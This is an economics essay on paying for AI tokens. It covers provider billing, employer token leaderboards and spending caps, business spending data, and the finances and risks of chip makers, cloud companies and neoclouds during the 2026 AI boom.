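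Repeat business has a similar weakness. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 people played buyers and sellers under 16 sets of rules. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before did little to increase buyers' and sellers' combined gains. But these buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from public reviews or published audits.

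Competition lowered prices in the experiment, but it didn't increase the joint gain unless sellers had to provide a service that solved the buyer's problem. A company that buys tokens for many similar tasks has one advantage over the people in the experiment, because it can try several providers and compare the cost of a finished task. It doesn't need to know whether an expensive provider is padding, misreporting or inefficient. This comparison protects the company if at least one rival offers a better deal.

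A contract can limit the damage with a spending cap, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a cap doesn't reveal whether the provider inflated the bill. A large customer could also demand the right to an independent audit. Padding would be harder to challenge under a contract than misreporting, because the model did produce every token on the bill. The contract would need to specify how many tokens the task should take, or what the provider may do to lengthen an answer.

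In the experiment, the legal duty to solve the buyer's problem made the largest difference. It prevented undertreatment, but sellers could still overcharge. A similar duty for AI providers would help a customer who received a cheaper model that failed at the task, but not one who received a correct answer with an inflated bill.

Existing AI law offers limited help with billing. In their work on audits, Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a provision of the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. But they note in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that such laws mainly concern safety and fundamental rights, not accurate bills. General rules against fraud and misleading sales would still apply to a false token count, but the customer would first need evidence that the count was false. For a closed model with hidden reasoning, the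 provider holds most of that evidence.

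## Employers who reward or ration token use

Even when a provider bills honestly, a company can pay for tokens it doesn't need, because its employees decide how many to use. Employees pick the task and often the model, their employer pays, and the provider earns more when they use more tokens. In early 2026 some large employers rewarded or praised heavy use. This encouraged tokenmaxxing, which means using as many tokens as possible to show productivity or status. By the summer several of these employers had set limits instead.

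Employees still start most business use of AI. Stevens (2026) examined token use by Ramp's business customers in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly use in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its 6.5% share of card payments. If agents worked evenly through the week without anyone to direct them, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Sunday's actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025, so use has moved further into the working week.

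### What happens when the user doesn't pay

In the earlier square-root example, *n* million tokens are worth 2√*n* dollars and cost $1 per million. Suppose the user is an employee who cares about the value of the work, but for whom the effort of writing requests and reading answers is equivalent to losing 25 cents per million tokens.

Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and using them takes effort that an employee values at 25 cents. An employee who treats the employer's money as their own stops when another million tokens would be worth only $1.25. An employee who ignores the bill stops when another million would be worth only 25 cents. If a leaderboard then gives that second employee status they value at 15 cents per million tokens, they stop when another million would be worth only 10 cents.

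| | Employee considers the bill | Employee ignores the bill | Employee also gains status from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.64 million | 16 million | 100 million |
| Value of the work | $1.60 | $8 | $20 |
| Token bill | $0.64 | $16 | $100 |
| Employer's gain or loss | +$0.96 | −$8 | −$80 |

If the status an employee gained from using tokens were worth 25 cents per million, it would offset all the effort of using them, and the employee would have no reason to stop. An agent left running overnight takes almost no effort per token, so even a small reward could have this effect.

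Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. A manager who checks token counts without telling employees may learn which of them have taken up AI tools. Once employees know that a high count earns praise, the count also reflects how much they want the praise.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that such a reward can also harm work that nobody measures. In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The best reward for the measured task is proportional to

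*B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task. The employee takes *s* hours from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one.

Suppose an extra hour of directing coding agents is worth $60 after the token bill but takes half an hour away from checking code, which is worth $150 an hour. The employer loses $15 overall, so it should not reward the extra hour. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when one task is easy to measure, as long as people do some work without a bonus.

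### Meta's "Claudeonomics" board

One Meta employee built the best-known leaderboard and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. The Information, a technology news site, published these numbers on 6 April, and the leaderboard was offline two days later.

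Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken the board down without being asked to by the company. A message on the board gave the leak of its data as the reason. Meta's statement covered only the closure, so the token counts rest on The Information's reporting. The same report described a separate, official dashboard for software engineers.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, puts the month's tokens at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and at more than $100 million after a likely discount. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost over $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. Both public-price estimates are probably too high, because coding agents mostly re-read cached text at a fraction of the input price. Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses* reports that Ramp customers paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, including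 cached text. At that rate, Meta's tokens would cost about $60 million, or some $700 per employee, and the top user's would cost $281,000. Meta may have paid different prices and used a different mix of models.

Reports by Gergely and The Decoder show that some of the 60 trillion tokens were padding, but not how many. Meta engineers who spoke anonymously to Gergely described agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and throwaway work by people at the top of the leaderboard. One blamed careless AI-written code for some service outages. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of harm to work that isn't measured. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* also describes employees who left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

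Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended heavy token use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Bosworth gave no measurements, and one exceptional engineer's results are a poor guide to what the other 85,000 employees would achieve with the same budget.

A long-serving engineer suggested to Gergely that Meta wanted employees to use AI more because records of their work with it could help train its next coding model. If so, even tokens that produced no useful software might have been worth something to Meta. The engineer only suspected this, and most employers could not benefit in this way because they don't train models.

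### Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce

The Financial Times revealed Amazon's token-use leaderboard on 12 May. Unnamed employees said that colleagues were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings (Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching the counts anyway. A leaderboard can therefore change behaviour even when the employer does not formally reward a high ranking.

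Amazon did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions about this account, and it closed the leaderboard soon afterwards. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", which suggests that Amazon's management believed at least some of the complaints.

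Employees can pad their token use out of fear of a low score as much as desire for a high one. An engineer at Microsoft, which had run a token leaderboard since January, told Gergely about raising their count by asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, having it build prototypes to throw away, and giving it jobs that were quicker to do by hand. The engineer wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, rather than to top the rankings.

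According to an engineer at Salesforce, the company set a minimum for employees' spending on AI coding tools. At one point it was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A program on employees' computers showed the minimum and how much they had spent. Employees could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone did this, the average would keep rising. At 5% above the previous month's average each month, spending would double in a little over 14 months, whether or not the extra tokens were useful.

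The Microsoft and Salesforce accounts are good evidence of how someone can game a token count. Because each account comes from one unnamed engineer, they are weak evidence of how many people at either company did so.

### Uber's exhausted budget

Uber's overspending is better documented because its executives discussed it publicly. Praveen Neppalli Naga, its chief technology officer, told The Information in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. In *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*, Stanciuc (2026) describes this as the Claude Code budget.

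The amount Uber spent on AI tools is less certain. 虎嗅网's *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that AI tools cost Uber between $500 and $2,000 a month per engineer. It multiplies $1,000 by about 6,000 engineers and four months to reach $24 million. The article's summary presents this outside estimate as Uber's budget. The $24 million equals 0.7% of the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025.

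Overspending a budget doesn't prove waste, since the budget may have been based on a poor forecast. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, raised a more serious doubt when he said that usage figures were extraordinary but that he could not yet see a link between higher AI spending and successful new features. Features take time to build, so a few months of heavy spending might not have shown results yet. But Macdonald had access to Uber's records and an interest in showing that the money was well spent, so his doubt is more persuasive than an outsider's.

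In June an Uber spokesperson confirmed that the company had capped spending on AI coding tools. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), each employee can spend up to $1,500 a month on each tool. Several later reports, including Rogelberg's, left out "per tool", which made the cap look tighter than it was. An engineer with two tools can spend $3,000. At Anthropic's average of $13 per active day for Claude Code, a developer who worked 21 days in a month would spend $273, so the cap affects only unusually heavy users.

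### How Uber brought its costs under control

The cap was only part of Uber's response. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports the company's figures from August. Weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total AI spending had stayed level since April. With the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak. The cost of a session was 52% below its June high.

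Uber sent smaller tasks to cheaper models and showed engineers the running cost of each session as they worked. It also limited interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, which reduces how much old conversation an agent re-reads at each step.

Another change was to store old text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. At Anthropic's usual rates, a ten-minute break means paying for five-minute storage twice, for a total of 2.5 times the input price. One-hour storage costs at most 2.1 times the input price, including reading the text back, which is at least 16% less. For an engineer who never pauses for more than five minutes, one-hour storage costs up to 60% more.

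These savings came from how Uber's programs used the models, which customers can control even when they can't see how a model reasons. Finding the savings also took skilled staff. A company that spends a few dollars per employee has little reason to assign an engineer to look for them.

Uber's figures do not resolve Macdonald's doubt. The company reports that agents submit more than 70% of its code changes and carry out over 30,000 tasks a day, but these numbers, like token counts, measure activity. Uber's figures also show that it pays less for each request, but they do not show whether the requests led to better products.

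### The case for a temporary push

Employers had a reasonable motive for encouraging use, because learning a new tool takes effort now, while the benefits come later and go largely to the employer. If a salaried employee spends ten hours learning a tool that saves an hour a week, the employer recovers the time in ten weeks, but the employee may gain nothing except more work. A temporary reward can make the effort worthwhile for the employee.

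Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, rejects leaderboards but takes the argument for them seriously. Conaway writes for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which found that about 30% of developers trusted AI output "a little" or "not at all". Some may be right to distrust it for their kind of work, but they can't know without trying it. A leaderboard can prompt them to experiment, and it can identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues.

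Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, considered Amazon's reported methods unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. His point supports some reward for trying AI, but not one that keeps growing with use, because an employee learns a lot from the first few weeks with a coding agent and very little from leaving it to run all night.

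Shopify, the e-commerce company, shows how an employer can limit the damage. After it started a token leaderboard in 2025, its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were building, a question that would be awkward for anyone who had padded their count. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also suspends employees' token access when their spending jumps within a day, until they confirm that the spending was intentional. This has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems.

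Thawar also told Gergely that looking at whose tokens cost the most revealed more than looking at who used the most. Developers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing complex work. This measure is probably harder to inflate by re-reading old text, because those tokens are cheap. But if it became a target, employees could still game it by choosing expensive models for simple jobs.

Leaderboards meant to spread knowledge of AI can also discourage people from sharing what they learn. Conaway cites reports of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. DORA advises measuring use by team or type of work, and judging success by results such as how often code needs reworking.

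### Whether more tokens produce more work

Figures from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks engineering teams' work, suggest that heavy AI users produce more. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others but consumed ten times the resources. But Conaway cites an account in which teams delivered only marginally more software at ten times the cost.

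Whether doubled output is worth ten times the tokens depends on how much the developer already spends on them. Suppose a developer is paid $15,000 a month and uses $200 of tokens. Raising the token bill to $2,000 would double the output for an extra $1,800, far less than the cost of hiring a second developer. If the developer already used $2,000 of tokens, the tenfold increase would cost an extra $18,000, and hiring a second developer would be cheaper.

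The last tokens are also worth less than the average token, as in the square-root example. If a smooth curve connected the ordinary developer to the heavy user, output would grow roughly with the 0.3 power of token use, and an extra token would add only a fifth as much output for the heavy user as for the ordinary one.

Even this may be too generous, because the tokens may not have caused the extra output. Productive developers may use more tokens because they have more work to give an agent. To measure the effect, an employer would have to randomly assign different token budgets to similar teams. More output can also mean more mistakes. InternetUA reports that a survey by the software company Faros AI found that productivity and the number of bugs rose together.

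Ramp's *Spring 2026 business spending report* (2026) found that the quarter of its customers that spent most on AI more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while those that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT's release, so it is less likely that the heavy spenders had been growing faster all along. But a company whose sales rose for another reason could also afford more AI, and companies that sell AI products would both buy many tokens and benefit from the AI boom.

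Time saved by using AI may not turn into output. Rogelberg reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said regular use of AI saved them eight hours a week. But 66% had received little or no guidance on what to do with the saved time, and half did not spend it on other strategic work.

### Caps and cheaper models

Other employers also cut back. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) cites reports that AT&T had restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta was limiting spending on AI tools. Stanciuc reports that the software company Atlassian gave its engineers AI budgets. Walmart restricted tools that generate spreadsheets and presentations, according to 赵's *企业AI账单失控*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

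The same article repeats a claim that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. No named source has confirmed the story, and the size of the figure also warrants caution. At the $1.00 per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid for Opus 4.6, $500 million would buy 500 trillion tokens, about eight times what Meta's board recorded in a month. The company could have used fewer tokens if it paid a much higher price.

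A cap limits the employer's spending, but a single cap for everyone can stop valuable work. In the square-root example, the employee who considers the bill uses 0.64 million tokens. An employee whose work is worth ten times as much would use 64 million, and the employer would gain $96 after paying for the tokens. If the employer capped everyone at 0.64 million, it would gain only $15.36 from this employee. Uber's high limit avoids most of this loss but allows a good deal of waste.

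Switching to a cheaper model saves money without reducing use. Ramp's customers paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, 38% less than for Opus 4.6. The saving on a finished task could be smaller if the cheaper model needed more attempts, though it is unlikely to need them for an email. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said in ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) that many companies used Opus for everything, including emails.

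### What Ramp's data show

The most detailed figures on the retreat come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which reported in September that the price businesses paid per million tokens, after caching and discounts, had fallen 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 to $0.68. Some businesses told Ramp that they now steered employees to cheaper models by default, which may help explain why the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45%.

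Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% between 1 August and early September. The switch to cheaper models explains little of this fall. If advanced models cost $1.00 per million tokens and the others $0.62, as Opus and Sonnet did in April, reducing the advanced models' share from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by only about 4%. Most of the drop probably came from price cuts, including an 80% cut in the price of OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model.

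Later data have cast doubt on Ramp's report that the top 1% of spenders cut back in August. The table shows the group's monthly spending per employee as Ramp first published it and after late-arriving transactions were included.

| Month in 2026 | First figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | about $7,400 | $7,976 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | – |
| October | $10,199 | – |

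The Ramp AI Index's revised figure for August is 7% higher than the July figure Ramp had compared August with. July's figure may have risen again too, so spending could still have dipped slightly. But the reported cut of nearly 10% is no longer good evidence that heavy users reduced their spending. Ramp had warned that the estimate could change and that many engineers take holidays in August.

Spending has since reached a new peak. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending among Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, and that the top 1% spent 9% more per employee than in September. *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, says the group's spending per employee has roughly tripled since January. The median company that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee.

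The price fell further, though not steadily. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, it was $0.76 per million tokens in the week ending 25 September and $0.56 in the week ending 23 October, about half of March's peak. Between those two weeks, businesses used 37% more tokens across all providers and spent 9% more on them.

Advanced models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. The increase doesn't show that their share of tokens has recovered from 45%, because expensive models make up a larger share of spending than of tokens.

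Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but their spending had fallen from its summer high. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Some of the growth behind the new peak therefore came from customer service, and the peak doesn't mean that engineers have gone back to tokenmaxxing. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheaper models.

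Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use its cards or bill-payment service. It misses free tools and accounts that employees pay for themselves. The figures for spending per employee cover only companies that pay for AI, and the top 1% are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture-capital backing. Token prices and volumes come from a smaller group that tracks its token spending with Ramp, which says the group isn't representative. The data are therefore a better guide to young technology companies than to employers the size of Amazon or Walmart.

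### How far buyers can correct the incentive

Employers were able to stop rewarding token use within months without a provider's cooperation, and their bills helped them do it. 赵 notes that many employees had first used AI through flat-fee subscriptions or capped trials, which hid what their tokens cost. Once companies paid for each token, managers could see how much heavy use cost. Per-token pricing gives providers a reason to encourage waste, but it also makes that waste easier for customers to notice.

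Providers benefited from tokenmaxxing, and some people in the industry promoted it, including Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who urged employers to give engineers large token budgets. But the leaderboards at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were internal, and employees padded their token use because they wanted status or feared looking idle. Employees might have behaved similarly if providers had charged by the finished task and employers had ranked staff by the number of tasks they ordered.

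Competition has given buyers some power over prices. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90% in October to match OpenAI's Luna. Customers willing to use small models for simple work can now use the rivalry between the two companies to seek lower prices. Buyers have less power when they need the best models, although Kharazian expects competition from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

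The top 1% of business customers provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so that revenue would fall quickly if these customers cut back together. But many of them are spending investors' money in a race to grow, which may make them slower to cut spending than an established company with thin margins.

Spending may have kept rising because employers replaced wasteful use with useful work, or because cheaper tokens made waste easier to tolerate. Ramp's data don't show which, because they cover what companies paid, not what they got for it.

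## What chip and cloud sellers earn from the boom, and what they risk

Someone has to buy computers before customers can use and pay for tokens, and much of that money goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, which left about $87 billion after the direct cost of its products. After a further $9.2 billion in operating expenses, Nvidia made an operating profit of 67 cents on every dollar of sales.

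Companies that sell tokens have kept far less. The Information reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025 on its sales to businesses and developers. It also reported that in the first half of 2025 OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion, spent more than that on research and development, and had an operating loss of about $7.8 billion.

Those figures are old for companies growing this fast. Roytburg reports OpenAI's claim that its revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July 2026. But OpenAI is not yet a safe borrower. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent on a data-centre campus in Ohio, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

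Data-centre owners sit between the chip maker and the model provider. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Whether these buyers make a profit depends mainly on how fully they can use the chips.

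### Why owners of idle chips cut their prices

Suppose a cluster of processors costs its owner $10 million a month whether or not anyone uses it. Running it at full capacity costs another $1 million, mostly for electricity, and produces 10 trillion tokens, so the average cost is $1.10 per million tokens. At half capacity, the owner spends $10.5 million to produce 5 trillion tokens, and the average cost rises to $2.10. As long as the cluster has spare capacity, an extra million tokens costs only $0.10.

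If the owner charges $1.50 per million tokens and sells half its capacity, it loses $3 million a month. It could sell the idle half to new customers for $0.60 per million, which is well below its average cost but six times the additional cost of producing those tokens. Its monthly loss would then fall to $0.5 million.

| Sales | Revenue | Running cost | Left to pay fixed costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
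| Full use at $1.50 | $15.0m | $1.0m | $14.0m | +$4.0m |
| Half use at $1.50 | $7.5m | $0.5m | $7.0m | −$3.0m |
| Half at $1.50, half at $0.60 | $10.5m | $1.0m | $9.5m | −$0.5m |
| Full use at $0.80 | $8.0m | $1.0m | $7.0m | −$3.0m |
| Half use at $0.80 | $4.0m | $0.5m | $3.5m | −$6.5m |

Existing customers will eventually ask for the lower price too. Even then, the owner earns more by cutting everyone's price to anything above $0.80 than by leaving half the cluster idle, as long as the cut fills the cluster.

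One owner can fill its cluster by taking customers from rivals, but the owners can't all do this at once. If every cluster were half empty and every owner cut its price from $1.50 to $0.80, the owners would be worse off unless customers bought at least twice as many tokens. That requires a price elasticity of about 1.1, close to the preliminary short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues. With a lower elasticity, each owner would still have a reason to undercut the others, and together they would lose more money. The price could fall almost to $0.10 before an owner would rather switch its machines off.

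Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was more hopeful when he spoke to investors in February. He argued that "compute is revenues" because a company without computing can't produce tokens to sell (Fortune, 2026). This is true of a provider with customers waiting, but another rack of chips in a half-empty cluster adds costs and no revenue.

The chip maker's profit on the cluster doesn't depend on which of the table's scenarios occurs. Suppose the owner bought the chips for $360 million and is paying for them over five years. Ignoring interest, that accounts for $6 million of the monthly fixed cost. At a 75% gross margin, the chip maker made a gross profit of $270 million on delivery, while the owner needs five years of good sales to earn its money back.

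### Cloud companies and the bond market

Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already profitable when the boom began, so they could pay for many data centres from their own earnings. But the cost of construction has outgrown those earnings. Morgan Stanley's *Research Bridging Data Center Gap* gave an early estimate that large cloud companies would fund $1.4 trillion of investment from their cash flow, and that outside investors would have to supply another $1.5 trillion.

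Much of the outside money comes from bonds. Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the large cloud companies and related infrastructure companies would issue $400 billion in bonds in 2026, roughly ten times as much as in 2024. Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together issued nearly $60 billion in February.

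The $400 billion would be about 18% of the American investment-grade bonds that Morgan Stanley expected that year. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from the Wall Street Journal, which counted 49% of new investment-grade bonds as linked to AI. The Journal's definition is probably broader, since chip suppliers, data-centre developers and electricity companies are also borrowing for AI. Nvidia issued $25 billion of bonds in June.

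Oracle shows how exposed a large cloud company can become. Its free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after investment, was approaching minus $40 billion in August, according to Wallstreetcn's *Is the Critical Moment for Capital Arriving?* (2026). The cost of insuring its debt against default had risen to 1.8% of the insured amount a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, as traders commonly assume, that price implies about a 3% chance of default each year. The real chance may be lower, because sellers of the insurance expect a profit.

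A cloud company with large earnings from other businesses can keep a half-empty cluster for years and treat it as a bad investment, but a company that relies on lenders may not be able to keep one that long.

### Neoclouds and their debt

Neoclouds are companies that rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. Suppose the owner in the example is a neocloud, and $8 million of its $10 million in monthly fixed costs goes to its lenders. At half use and a price of $1.50, it has only $7 million to pay them with. If it also sells the idle half at $0.60, it has $9.5 million and can make the payment, though it still loses money.

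Debt therefore gives a neocloud a stronger reason to cut prices than a richer rival has. But if other owners also cut prices and the market price falls to $0.80, the neocloud will miss its payment even with a full cluster.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave finance data centres before finding tenants for them, according to Roytburg. She reports that Morgan Stanley has identified up to $300 billion of bonds for neocloud construction that could be vulnerable if token prices don't hold up. Token prices had been falling since March, by Ramp's measure.

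The $300 billion is the debt exposed to this risk, and lenders would lose all of it only if every borrower failed and the data centres were worthless. A neocloud with a long contract receives the same rent whatever happens to token prices, as long as its tenant can pay. A neocloud is at risk when it has no tenant, when its contract ends before its debt is repaid, or when its tenant is a model provider that is losing money.

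Large cloud companies also rent capacity from smaller ones. An investor quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *$90 Billion In Bonds Adds To AI Market Pressure* (2025) argues that the large companies often get extremely favourable terms, which leaves the smaller company exposed if its borrowing costs rise. His example is Microsoft's $9.7 billion deal with the neocloud IREN. Microsoft must pay rent for the length of the contract, but IREN bears the risk that the chips will earn less afterwards.

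A default wouldn't take the chips off the market. If a new owner bought the hypothetical cluster cheaply enough to halve its fixed costs, it could break even at $0.60 per million tokens, compared with $1.10 for owners who had paid full price. One neocloud's failure could therefore keep down the prices others can charge, and customers would benefit from computing that the failed company's lenders had paid for.

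### How long the chips will earn money

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. If a cloud company spends $60 billion on chips and assumes they will last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it assumes three years, it records $20 billion. The cash spent is the same, but the longer assumed life makes its early profits look $10 billion a year higher.

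Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would last. He estimated that this would lead them to understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumption of four to six years matched how long the chips lasted in practice, and that customers were still making heavy use of chips from 2020.

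The buyers also disagree about how long servers will stay useful. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

Old chips are still busy, but this does not settle the dispute, because they may be earning far less than their owners expected when they chose a six-year life. In the example, the owner has already paid for the cluster, so it would keep the cluster running at any price above $0.10 per million tokens.

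A chip can also become obsolete while it still works, especially where electricity is scarce. Suppose the site has power for only one cluster, tokens sell for $0.60 per million, and the old chips bring in $5 million a month after running costs. If new chips used the same power, cost $6 million a month and produced more than twice as many tokens, the owner would earn more by replacing the old ones before they wore out.

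Nvidia's plans for the Ohio campus assume replacements of this kind. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes 20-year leases during which the site could go through several generations of chips, each worth $150 billion to $200 billion in sales. The building and its power supply may well keep their value for that long, so long-term debt suits them better than it suits the chips. Bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach compared long-term bonds backed by processors to 30-year bonds backed by bananas, according to Wallstreetcn.

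A chip maker benefits when its chips have short useful lives, as long as its customers can afford replacements. Customers may not be able to if their old chips haven't earned back their cost.

### What happened to Cisco

Cisco, which makes equipment for directing internet traffic, was the best-known shovel seller of the dot-com boom. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Equipment was scarce that year, so some customers ordered more than they needed, and Cisco placed large advance orders for components to keep up. Then internet start-ups and young telephone companies, some of which had borrowed from Cisco to buy its equipment, ran out of money.

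Cisco's revenue fell 30%, from $6.75 billion in the quarter ending January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the next. It wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory that it no longer expected to sell. Its shares fell from about $80 in March 2000 to less than $9 in October 2002 and did not return to their peak until December 2025.

Cisco survived and was profitable again in the year to July 2002. In that sense, it was safer than many of the companies that had bought its equipment. But its shareholders had paid for growth that didn't come, and those who bought at the peak lost almost 90% of their money within three years.

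A 30% fall from the October quarter's level would take Nvidia's quarterly revenue to about $81 billion. Its revenue was about that much in the quarter to April 2026, when it made an operating profit of $53.5 billion, so it could withstand such a fall. Cisco wrote off inventory equal to a third of its best quarter's revenue. A write-off equal to a third of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter would be about $39 billion.

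### Nvidia's advance orders

Nvidia has committed to buy far more from its suppliers than it had a year ago. The table compares those commitments with its cost of revenue, the amount it spent on the products it sold in the quarter. The October 2025 figure comes from Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Commitments, in quarters of cost |
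|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn | $15.2bn | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119bn | $20.5bn | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279bn | $24.1bn | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $29.2bn | 13.4 |

At October's pace, the commitments would cover more than three years of production, but Nvidia expects to grow enough to need them. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company raised its forecast of revenue growth from 70% to 75% for the year ending January 2028. Revenue that year would be about $740 billion. At a gross margin of 71.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter, the commitments would cover a little under two years of production costs.

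Nvidia can cancel, postpone or change some of these agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay. Most of the increase in the July quarter was for memory, and as of July, almost all the commitments were due by January 2029. Memory that suits several generations of chips should be easier to use up than finished processors. But if many buyers cut back together, memory prices would probably fall, and Nvidia could be paying more than the market price.

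Nvidia has already had a small version of Cisco's problem. In the quarter to April 2025, the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, equal to a tenth of its revenue that quarter, for stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed. Demand elsewhere was growing so fast that the loss hardly slowed the company down, but it would not have that growth to rely on if demand fell everywhere.

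The forecast margin is also lower than October's 74.8%. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) links rising costs to a change in Nvidia's pricing plans. Suppliers of scarce parts can take some of the profit from a boom, so the shovel seller doesn't keep all of it.

### How far Nvidia depends on its customers

At the end of July, five direct customers owed Nvidia 70% of the $63.1 billion it was waiting to receive. One direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Some of these customers are manufacturers that build servers for others, so the figures don't show exactly which companies the chips are for.

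Customers are also taking longer to pay, a risk that a merchant selling shovels for cash did not face. Nvidia waited an average of 60 days for payment in July, up from 45 in April, because it had given some customers with good credit ratings more time. Its operations brought in $24.1 billion of cash in the July quarter, down from $50.3 billion in the previous quarter, although net income rose slightly to $59.7 billion. Higher tax payments and a build-up of stock before a new product contributed to the drop in cash.

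Nvidia has also taken on some of its customers' risks by agreeing to rent up to $36 billion of computing from AI clouds that buy its chips. The clouds can instead sell that computing to other customers at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. If they can't find other customers, Nvidia has to pay, so the agreements insure the clouds against idle chips.

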